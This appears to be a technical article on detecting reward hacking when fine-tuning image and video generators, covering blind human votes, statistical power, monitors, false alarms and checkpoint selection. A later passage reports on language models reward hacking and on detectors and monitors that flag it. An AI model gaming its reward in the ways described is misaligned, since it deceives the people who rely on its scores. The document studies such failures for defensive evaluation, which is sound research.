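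A test that omits the reference model can show that one training method produces better images than another, but not whether either method improved the images. It therefore cannot establish reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires the fine-tuned model to be worse than the reference model.

### What "double-blind" adds

In a single-blind test, only the raters do not know which model made which image. In a double-blind test, the people running it do not know either, so they cannot drop hints, discard inconvenient votes or stop collecting votes when their favourite is ahead. Software that shuffles the images and records the answers provides much of this protection, and setting the number of votes and the rules for excluding raters in advance provides most of the rest.

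Ye and colleagues describe the votes in their DDRL experiments as double-blind. A website showed two videos in random order, and voters saw no results until they had finished. But about half of the fifteen voters had co-written the paper, and hiding the models' names helps little if a voter can recognise a model by its style. Ye and colleagues describe DanceGRPO's videos as over-colourised and Flow-GRPO's as blurry and jittering.

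The other voters knew nothing about the paper, so separate results for the two groups would show whether familiarity mattered. Researchers can also ask raters at the end which model they think made each image. If they are right much more often than chance, the test was not really blind.

### Win rates, ties and intervals

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video generator with feedback from a vision-language model, documents its human test unusually well. The researchers drew 200 prompts at random from a public set and made three pairs of videos for each, with one video from the fine-tuned model and one from the reference model. Sixteen annotators each judged all 600 pairs, considering only how well the videos matched the prompt. The fine-tuned model won 29% of the 9,600 judgements, lost 17% and tied 54%.

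Two numbers summarise such a result:

net preference = wins − losses = 29 − 17 = 12 percentage points

win rate without ties = wins / (wins + losses) = 29 / 46 = 63%

Developers should report both. If 90% of the judgements had been ties, the same 63% win rate would have meant a net preference of only 2.6 points, and most viewers would not have noticed a difference.

Either number also needs an interval. If the 9,600 judgements were independent, the standard error of the net preference would be

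√((wins + losses − net²) / n) = √((0.46 − 0.12²) / 9,600) = 0.007

This gives a 95% interval of about 10.7 to 13.3 points. But the judgements are far from independent, because sixteen people looking at the same pair mostly see the same thing, and one annotator's 600 answers all reflect that person's taste. *Diffusion-DRF* therefore clusters the interval by prompt and by annotator to account for both. The resulting interval is 5 to 19 points, about five times as wide.

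An interval that wide is what about 350 independent judgements would give. A standard approximation, which considers only the prompts, shows where the rest went:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of judgements per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt. With 48 judgements per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, 9,600 judgements give only as much precision as 392 independent ones. Judging 400 different prompts once each would give slightly more precision for about 4% of the work. Adding prompts is therefore much more efficient than collecting more judgements of the same ones. A test still needs several annotators, so that no single person's taste decides it, but they don't all have to judge the same images.

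### How many judgements are enough

Suppose that, leaving out ties, people would choose the better model with probability p. The number of independent judgements needed to detect this preference is approximately

n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p · (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of finding a preference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, the chance of detecting a preference of size p.

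| True preference (p) | Judgements without ties | Total if 54% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,700 |
| 60% | about 195 | about 420 |
| 75% | about 30 | about 65 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. The numbers in the table are for one judgement per prompt. If several people judge each prompt, the effective number of judgements has to reach the number in the table.

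The human test in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme from *Diffusion-DRF*. For 30 prompts, one of the authors compared images from versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on pairs of images ranked by an OCR score. The author generally preferred the visual quality of images from ThermoDPO, the paper's own method, and its text accuracy was competitive with that of the other methods.

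Thirty judgements are enough to reliably detect a preference only if one model is preferred about 75% of the time or more. Even with no ties, a model has to win at least 21 of the 30 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The written protocol also doesn't mention hiding the model names or placing the images randomly, and the only rater had a stake in the outcome.

Other parts of the design are sound. Han and colleagues used the first 30 prompts in the test set instead of hand-picking prompts, allowed ties, and asked separately about text accuracy and visual quality. Their instructions define visual quality as realism, coherence and freedom from obvious artefacts. With more prompts and independent raters, the same questionnaire would make a good test.

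A small test is especially risky when a developer wants to show that fine-tuning did no harm. A net preference of +1 point with an interval from −8 to +10 is not significant, but the model may still be 8 points worse. A safer approach is to choose the largest acceptable loss beforehand, say 5 points, and require the whole interval to lie above −5. The *Diffusion-DRF* result passes this test for prompt match, but the annotators did not judge visual quality.

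### Votes on DDRL and its rivals

Ye and colleagues collected about 9,600 comparisons of videos made from 1,044 test prompts. Voters judged only which video they preferred and could declare a tie.

The clearest result comes from models trained for 256 iterations. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both reached higher rewards than the reference model, but people consistently preferred the reference model's videos. DDRL, which constrains the model with the ordinary diffusion loss, also raised the reward, and people tended to prefer its videos to the reference model's. These are direct comparisons with the reference model, so they are good evidence that the DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO runs ended in reward hacking in the strict sense.

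The paper's main results come from shorter runs of 128 iterations, which Ye and colleagues chose to reduce the hacking. Here every comparison has DDRL on one side. The table shows how many points each model trailed DDRL in net preference. The generators have 2 billion (2B) or 14 billion (14B) parameters, and VideoAlign and VBench are the two training rewards:

| Generator, reward and task | Reference model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
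|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign, text-to-video | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, VideoAlign, image-to-video | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, VBench, text-to-video | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, VBench, image-to-video | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, text-to-video | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, image-to-video | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, VBench, text-to-video | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 14B, VBench, image-to-video | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

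DDRL won all 24 comparisons, but the table does not show that DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO made the videos worse. DanceGRPO trailed DDRL by less than the reference model did in seven of the eight rows, and Flow-GRPO did so in five. So after 128 iterations, these models often look no worse than the reference model and may be better. Ye and colleagues treat it as a general sign of reward hacking when a model earns a higher reward than DDRL but fewer votes. By that rule, the DanceGRPO model in the first row is hacked, since its reward was 0.715 and DDRL's was 0.604. But it did much better against DDRL than the reference model did.

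Even this reading is uncertain, because it compares the reference model and DanceGRPO only through their results against DDRL. People might prefer DDRL to the reference model for its motion and to DanceGRPO for its natural colours. Only a direct vote between the reference model and DanceGRPO would show which of the two people prefer.

Many of the individual differences could also be noise. If the 9,600 votes were spread evenly over the table, each comparison had 400. With half of them ties, chance could produce a net preference of up to about 7 points in either direction, and 13 of the 24 values are below that. DDRL's overall lead is much more convincing than any single row because all 24 results favor it.

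On still images the differences were much larger. These are the votes on Ye and colleagues' OCR-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Method | OCR reward | Net preference against DDRL |
|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 |

A deficit of 53 points means DDRL won at least 76.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. Both rival methods tended to simplify the pictures and fill them with large, centred captions. Their OCR scores were slightly higher than DDRL's, so the training reward did not reveal the problem.

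Three held-out evaluators, ImageReward, CLIPScore and PickScore, ranked the methods in the same order as the voters, with DDRL first, Flow-GRPO second and DanceGRPO third. With only three models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that automatic evaluators can detect differences this large. The paper reports no vote between DDRL and the untuned image model, so it is unclear whether people would have preferred DDRL's pictures to the untuned model's.

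### Text accuracy improved, but quality fell

In the GDRO experiments, Wang and colleagues did include the untuned model in their human test. They showed 21 people 20 sets of four images, made by FLUX.1-dev before fine-tuning, by their own method GDRO and by two Flow-GRPO checkpoints. All the fine-tuned models had trained on the OCR reward. For each set, people picked a winner for text accuracy, for prompt match and for general quality, or declared a tie among the fine-tuned models:

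| Model (OCR reward) | Text accuracy | Prompt match | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.58) | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among fine-tuned models | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The reference model almost never won on text accuracy, so fine-tuning did improve the spelling. But people mostly saw no difference in accuracy between the fine-tuned models, although one of them scored 0.08 higher than the other two on the OCR reward. Much of that 0.08 gain therefore seems to come from letters that are easier for the software to read, not from text that people find more accurate. Over the same stretch of Flow-GRPO training, the share of quality wins fell from 17.9% to 8.1%. Asking people about accuracy and quality separately made this over-optimisation visible in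 their votes.

The votes also show a weakness in UnifiedReward, an automatic judge. It rated the earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint's images slightly higher for prompt match than the reference model's (3.29 against 3.26), but people chose the reference model more often (26.7% against 16.9%). People may have given more weight than the judge to missing parts of the scene and less to correct words.

When people choose one winner out of four, similar models can split the vote. The two Flow-GRPO checkpoints make similar pictures, so each may have taken wins from the other. Vote splitting cannot explain their poor result for quality, however, because together they won only 26% of the votes, less than the reference model alone.

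The tie option also didn't cover people who saw no difference between GDRO and the reference model, so they had to choose one anyway. The two received nearly equal shares of the votes for quality, which could mean that most people were indifferent or that two groups had strong and opposite preferences. Pairwise comparisons with a tie option would distinguish these cases.

Each percentage is based on 420 votes across only 20 prompts. If votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 420 votes would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Then the reference model's lead in quality over the later Flow-GRPO checkpoint, 139 votes to 34, would probably still be significant, but its lead over the earlier one, 139 to 75, would not be. The evidence that training had gone too far by 0.95 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had already done harm at 0.87.

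### How far annotators agree

*Diffusion-DRF* measures agreement between its sixteen annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic α is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The study's α was 0.72. With 29% wins, 54% ties and 17% losses, two answers picked at random would differ about 60% of the time. If the calculation treats all disagreements as equally large, an α of 0.72 means two annotators gave different answers to the same pair about 17% of the time.

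That is high agreement, but the annotators were checking whether the requested objects and actions appeared, which is a fairly factual task. People may agree less about which picture looks better.

The data behind *HPSv3++* offer indirect evidence on both questions. People compared images that one generator made from the same prompt, much as they would when comparing two similar checkpoints. Two automatic judges then checked each choice, and the researchers discarded it only if both disagreed with the person. This removed about 34% of the choices on prompt match (from 145,000 to 95,000) and about 29% of those on aesthetics (from 164,000 to 117,000).

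These shares are large, given that two judges who flipped coins independently would both disagree with the person only 25% of the time. *HPSv3++* treats the discarded choices as noisy labels, but the judges may also have made the same mistakes. The figures show that people and automatic judges often disagree on close comparisons, but not who is right. The judges overruled more choices on prompt match than on aesthetics, so the figures also do not support the idea that people agree less about aesthetics.

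A developer can measure how consistent raters are by showing some pairs twice, with the sides swapped, and counting how often the answer changes. Random inconsistency makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose 60% of people's considered choices favour one model, but raters accidentally give the opposite answer 20% of the time. The observed preference is then 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 56%, and detecting it takes about 540 judgements instead of 195. Errors that all raters share are worse, because they raise agreement and collecting more votes doesn't remove them.

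### What raters miss

Raters who see only one image from each model cannot notice lost variety, and neither can automatic judges that score one image at a time. In the *Diffusion-DRF* experiments, training on PickScore cut an automatic diversity score for the generated videos from 58.6 to 29.5.

People can judge variety if they see enough images at once. For example, a test could show eight images from each model for the same prompt and ask which set is more varied. DreamSim distances measure variety with less effort, but a human test can show whether viewers notice when it falls. Quality needs a separate question about single images, because people may prefer eight copies of a beautiful picture to eight different but ordinary ones.

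Raters can easily overlook subtle artefacts. Suppose fine-tuning adds a small flaw, such as a sixth finger, to 20% of the images and changes nothing else. If raters always notice the flaw and vote against it, and otherwise split evenly, the reference model wins 60% of the comparisons. If they notice it only half the time, it wins 55%, and detecting the damage takes about 780 judgements instead of 195. Asking raters to look for faults in hands, faces and text, and letting them enlarge the images, may save more work than recruiting more raters.

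If raters tend to prefer bright, saturated images at first glance, that bias would be harder to correct, because it would favour one of the most common results of reward hacking. The evidence for this preference is indirect. The reward models HPSv2 and HPS-v2.1 favour saturated or glossy pictures, but they may have learned this from people or may be unreliable on unusual images.

In votes collected by Ye and colleagues, people preferred the reference model's videos to the over-colourised ones DanceGRPO produced after 256 iterations, which suggests that any taste for exaggerated colours has limits. DanceGRPO did not show the same disadvantage after 128 iterations. People may like mildly exaggerated colours, or the shorter training may have done less damage.

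Han and colleagues argue that the type of reward affects how easily people notice that a model has moved away from realistic images. Training on an OCR reward does obvious damage to the rest of the picture, but after training on PickScore the pictures still look good, so the change is hard to notice. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it. If they are right, human comparison is least sensitive when the training reward comes from human preferences.

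Whether that is a failure of the test depends on what the developer wants. If the aim is to make pictures that people like at first sight, a win in a quick comparison is a success, even if the colours are unnatural. If the aim is realistic photographs, raters should judge separately which image looks more like a real photograph. Showing the same pairs once for two seconds and once without a time limit would show whether raters' preferences change when they can look longer.

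## Combining the signals to decide when to stop

Blind votes come closest to the true objective, but collecting them at every checkpoint would take too long. Ye and colleagues call their own voting labour-intensive and not always practical. A workable procedure is to narrow a run down to two or three checkpoints using signals that are quick to collect, then have people compare only those.

### Cheap checks often, expensive checks rarely

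| When | What to check | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Each reward component, spread of rewards within groups, clipping, KL divergence | None beyond the training images |
| Every checkpoint | Held-out judges, artefact detector and variety, always on the same prompts and seeds | About 1,000 |
| A few times per run | FID | 10,000 or more |
| Two or three final candidates | Blind comparison | A few hundred pairs per candidate |

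The settings in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* show roughly how much compute monitoring takes. Each training step generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts, using ten denoising steps per image, or 11,520 denoising steps in all. A monitoring set of 256 prompts with four images each, at 50 denoising steps per image, takes 51,200, which at the same resolution equals the image generation in 4.4 training steps. With a checkpoint every 30 training steps, monitoring adds about 15% to the compute for generating images, and a smaller percentage to the total, since training also updates the weights. Generating 10,000 images for FID takes as much compute as generating the images for 43 training steps, so it makes sense to compute FID only a few times.

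The judges, the artefact detector and the variety measure can all use the same 1,024 images. Checkpoints should be closer together at the start of the run, because variety can fall sharply within the first 30 steps.

### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a generator on the OCR reward and saves five checkpoints. The held-out judge rates images from 1 to 5, variety is the average DreamSim distance, and net human preference against the reference model is in percentage points.

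| Step | Training reward | Held-out judge | Variety | KL (nats) | Net human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 3.43 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 3.45 | 0.25 | 5 | +8 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 3.42 | 0.22 | 12 | +3 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 3.36 | 0.17 | 14 | −12 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 3.29 | 0.13 | 15 | −25 |

Suppose the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest reward within a KL budget of 15 nats. Every checkpoint is within the budget, so the developer picks step 400, the one people like least. The divergence grows by 12 nats in the first 200 steps, when the images are still better than the reference model's, and by only 3 nats in the next 200, when they become much worse. A budget of 13 nats would have worked, but the developer couldn't have worked out that number from the KL curve.

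If variety may fall by at most 20%, it must stay above 0.208. The last checkpoint that passes is step 200, where variety has fallen by 15%. The judge's score and human preference are both highest at step 100.

The corrected score that Wang and colleagues used in the GDRO experiments, reward × (rating − 3), is also highest at step 200, where it is 0.87 × 0.42 = 0.37, compared with 0.34 at step 100 and 0.33 at step 300. With separate minimum values, a gain in reward cannot make up for a loss elsewhere, so a checkpoint that loses too much variety is rejected.

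In this run, minimum values rule out steps 300 and 400 and leave steps 100 and 200. The gap between their net preferences, +8 and +3, could be noise, because with 500 independent judgements per checkpoint, half of them ties, each net preference has a standard error of about 3 points. A direct vote between the two checkpoints is therefore needed. The choice also depends on the developer's aim. Someone who sells software for making shop signs may prefer step 200 for its higher text accuracy, as long as people do not clearly dislike its pictures.

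### Setting thresholds from a pilot run

The 20% limit on lost variety worked because the numbers were made up. For a real model, the developer can find limits by running a pilot until the damage is obvious. People then look at images from every checkpoint, made with the same prompts and seeds, and mark where the images get worse. The developer shuffles the images and hides the step numbers because people who expect later images to be worse might see damage too early.

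If the invented run were such a pilot, step 200 would be the last good checkpoint and step 300 the first bad one. A useful threshold lies between their values, and the gap has to be large compared with the differences between runs:

separation = |value at last good checkpoint − value at first bad checkpoint| / standard deviation between runs

Variety falls from 0.22 to 0.17. If its value at the last good checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.01 across repeated pilots with different training seeds, the separation would be 5 standard deviations, and variety would make a good alarm. KL rises from 12 to 14 nats. If its standard deviation were 2 nats, the separation would be only 1 standard deviation, and no KL threshold would reliably tell good checkpoints from bad ones. Estimating the standard deviation takes at least two pilots, and two give only a rough figure.

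A pilot can also set a limit on the training reward. *Explore or Converge?* compares its method with others across a range of Aesthetic Scores and finds that its method is largely robust to reward hacking below a score of 7, with slight losses on other metrics late in training. A developer with that result could stop somewhat below 7. A reward limit carries over to faster or slower runs better than a step limit does, for the same reason that methods should be compared at matched reward.

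Even so, limits carry over only to similar runs:

- **Reward:** In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps, but plotted only the first 1,200 for the HPS reward because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.
- **Image size:** Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that the same rewards stayed useful for longer on images of 64 × 64 pixels than on images of 512 × 512. A cheap pilot at low resolution may therefore suggest a limit that is too late for the real run.
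- **Sampler:** KL thresholds depend on the noise level and the number of denoising steps.

The pilot is also the best time to find faults that no existing monitor measures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* describes an audit of 205 images on which the best checkpoint from a first round of training had failed. Garbled text and unwanted photorealism kept recurring, which led to the paper's detectors for both. Reviewing a few hundred failures takes about a day.

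Pilot runs take computation, but so does tuning without them. Ye and colleagues used about a million GPU hours in total, and more than 15% of that went to choosing settings for the rival methods, including training length and the strength of the KL penalty.

### When the signals disagree

Disagreement between signals is common and often informative, since each measures something different:

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to do next |
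|---|---|---|
| Training reward up, held-out judges down | Over-optimisation, or a wanted change that the judges dislike | Ask people to compare with an earlier checkpoint |
| All judges up, variety down | Each picture is better, but the model repeats itself | Look at eight seeds per prompt and apply the minimum set for variety |
| FID up, people pleased | A wanted change of style, or lost variety that raters of single images cannot see | Separate the mean term of FID from the rest, and check variety |
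| FID down, people displeased | Artefacts that the image features do not capture, or an unsuitable comparison set | Trust the people, and try other features |
| KL flat, artefacts appearing | One kind of change is replacing another, or the reference model is unreliable on these images | Stop, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
| KL up, everything else steady | Changes in the denoising path that barely affect the finished images, or a changed sampler setting | Check the settings and continue |
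| Judges steady, people displeased | A blind spot that the judges share | Collect the failures and build a detector for them |
| Aesthetic Score down, people pleased | More natural colours | Continue |

These readings are starting points. When FID rises and raters are pleased, for example, both explanations may be true, because a model can adopt an attractive style and also draw the same face for every seed. The variety measure distinguishes the two, so every check should include it.

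When human ratings and an automatic signal conflict on the quality of single images, the human ratings should usually take precedence, provided that the test was blind and large enough. The automatic measure is the better guide to variety unless the raters saw several images per prompt.

### Monitors that training has already used

A monitor is useful only if its errors are independent of what training optimizes. Adding the monitor to the reward, even with a small weight, removes this independence. A rise in its score is then no better evidence that the images have improved than a rise in the training reward.

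Developers often do this for good reasons. A detector that finds bent limbs is an obvious thing to train on, and Hong and colleagues improved realism by doing so. The way it enters the training matters, though. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* compares two ways of using its detectors. One adds a reward for images without the fault. The other is a veto: if the detector finds the fault in an image, the image loses any above-average preference score it had earned, but an image without the fault gains nothing. These are the shares of comparisons with the untuned FLUX.2 [dev] that each version won according to two AI judges:

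| Preference reward | Judge | Detectors as added reward | Detectors as veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own reward model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| The paper's own reward model | GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 56.7% |
| PickScore | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.9% | 57.1% |
| PickScore | GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 58.5% |

The veto was better by 9 to 17 points in every case. The paper attributes this to the veto giving the model no new score to optimize. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be chance, but the agreement across two rewards and two judges makes a real effect likely. The model can still learn which faults the detector misses, so a detector used as a veto cannot serve as an independent monitor either.

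Less direct links between the reward and the judge are easier to overlook. In the same paper, one Gemini model wrote the checklists for the reward that measures faithfulness to the prompt, and another Gemini model judged the finished images. If both models prioritise the same things in a prompt, the judge will favour what the training rewarded. The results do not show a consistent bias of this kind. The first-round model trained with the paper's own reward model had a win rate of 64.2% when Gemini was the judge and 56.1% when GPT-5.4 was, but the one trained with PickScore had a higher win rate with GPT-5.4 (61.1%) than with Gemini (58.1%).

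A monitor also becomes less reliable when developers use it to tune settings. A developer who tries 20 values of the learning rate and β and keeps the one with the best held-out score has optimised that score without computing its gradient. For a check that tuning hasn't affected, the developer can reserve one evaluator, preferably with a different architecture and different training data from the reward, and use it only once, after choosing the final checkpoint. If the developer responds to a bad result by choosing another checkpoint, the evaluator has become an ordinary monitor, and the developer needs a new reserved evaluator.

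### Reporting the score that chose the checkpoint

Even a perfectly independent monitor gives a biased result if the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score and then reports that score. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, with a true score of 3.43, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth:

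3.43 + 1.16 · 0.02 ≈ 3.45

This is the score at step 100 of the invented run. If the judge were that noisy, luck alone would produce an apparent improvement over the reference model at least this large. Choosing among 20 checkpoints raises the expected error to 1.87 standard deviations.

The main results in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* have this problem. For each run, the paper tests checkpoints at steps 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 on 1,000 prompts and reports the best win rate, using the same prompts and judge to choose the checkpoint and to score it. The bias is probably small. Without ties, a win rate over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so choosing the best of five equally good checkpoints adds less than 2 points. The bias cannot explain most of the gap between 64.2% and 56.1%, which mainly reflects how differently the two judges rate the images.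 GPT-5.4 scored the same prompts, so its figures do not correct for any luck in the choice of prompts.

The paper also provides a much better test. The organisation behind it runs Arena, a website where users vote blind between images from different models. There the first-round model scored 1,190, compared with 1,133 for the untuned FLUX.2 [dev]. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points corresponds to a win rate of

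1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 57.5, this is about 58%. The margins of error on such scores are around 14 points, so the figure is uncertain by a few percentage points. It is good evidence that the improvement is real because it comes from new prompts and human voters, neither of which was used to choose the checkpoint.

Most developers have no such website, but before training they can divide their prompts into one set for monitoring, one for choosing among the final candidates, and one for the figure they report. The split matters for human votes as well. If developers used votes to choose step 100 over step 200, its net preference of +8 is the better of two noisy results, and a fresh vote on new prompts will probably give a slightly lower number.

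Writing the rule down in advance limits the remaining freedom in choosing a checkpoint. The rule should give the interval between checkpoints, the minimum values, the tie-break and what happens if no checkpoint passes. Passaro and colleagues used a rule that covers most of this for their matched-reward comparison. If a run never reached the set reward, they took the checkpoint with the highest reward, or the earliest one if several tied. They measured reward on the full test set, which included the prompts they used to measure variety. This overlap does little harm, because a checkpoint that scores well on reward by chance will not necessarily do so on variety. The overlap would have mattered if they had chosen checkpoints by variety and then reported variety.

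### False alarms and misses

More monitors catch more kinds of damage, but they also give more false alarms. Suppose a developer uses four monitors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm at any checkpoint, and their errors are independent. Over ten good checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

If the rule requires two monitors to give an alarm at the same checkpoint, this falls to about 13%. But that rule would often miss damage that only one monitor can detect, such as a loss of variety while every judge's score is rising.

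A single alarm should prompt someone to look at a page of images generated from fixed prompts and seeds, which takes a few minutes. The run should be stopped only if there is a second alarm at the next checkpoint or the images are visibly damaged. A false alarm then usually wastes only a few minutes, so the thresholds can be strict.

Missing the damage for a while also does little harm if the earlier checkpoints are saved. In the Flow-GRPO run trained on the OCR reward, which Wang and colleagues scored at steps 160 and 400, the pictures got worse over the 89 GPU hours between the two checkpoints, but anyone who had saved the earlier one lost only computing time. The harm is greater if the damaged model reaches users, so it makes sense to be lenient about continuing a run but strict about which checkpoint to release.

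False alarms do more harm when a detector acts automatically. A detector for unwanted photorealism, for instance, raises a false alarm if it flags an image whose prompt asked for a photograph. When *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* applied its vetoes to all prompts, the win rate under Gemini was 55.9%, compared with 63.5% when each veto applied only to prompts where the fault mattered. With PickScore as the preference reward, the difference was negligible (57.0% against 57.1%). A monitor should also apply each detector only to prompts where the fault matters, because otherwise a change in the mix of prompts could trigger a false alarm.

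No published study seems to have measured how often a combined detector misses damage or raises false alarms during the training of an image generator. Ye and colleagues list warning signs but give no error rates for them. In the GDRO experiments, Wang and colleagues mark the start of reward hacking at the peak of the corrected score but do not check that point against people's judgements across many runs. Hong and colleagues come closest by testing judges on pairs of clean and flawed images, but their test concerns individual images rather than the decision to stop a run.

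In research on language models, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking on 5,021 responses from six datasets. The best detector had an AUROC, the probability that a hacked response gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, of 0.962. When every detector used the same threshold of 0.5, they wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of clean responses. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate of these false alarms. Its AUROC of 0.817 shows that it could partly distinguish hacked responses from clean ones, but its suspicion scores were too high overall. A higher threshold chosen for that detector would have produced fewer false alarms.

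The results also show that a threshold can work poorly on new data. On two datasets in which models use tools over many turns, four of the strongest detectors caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer hacks than on the other datasets. Quan and colleagues note that these datasets differ in several ways, so tool use may not be the cause. Similarly, limits set for an image generator in a pilot on OCR could fail on PickScore.

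*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests the decision to stop more directly by using a reward-hacking detector to end the training of Llama 2 7B, a language model. It reports a higher win rate from stopping early than from training to the end, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 both judged the responses and labeled which ones were hacking, so the same errors could affect the detector's validation and the reported win rate.

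A convincing test of a detector for image generators would need many training runs, because each run has only one stopping point. If a detector caught the damage in all ten runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). Showing that it misses fewer than 5% would take 59 damaged runs without a miss, and a similar number of healthy runs to measure false alarms.
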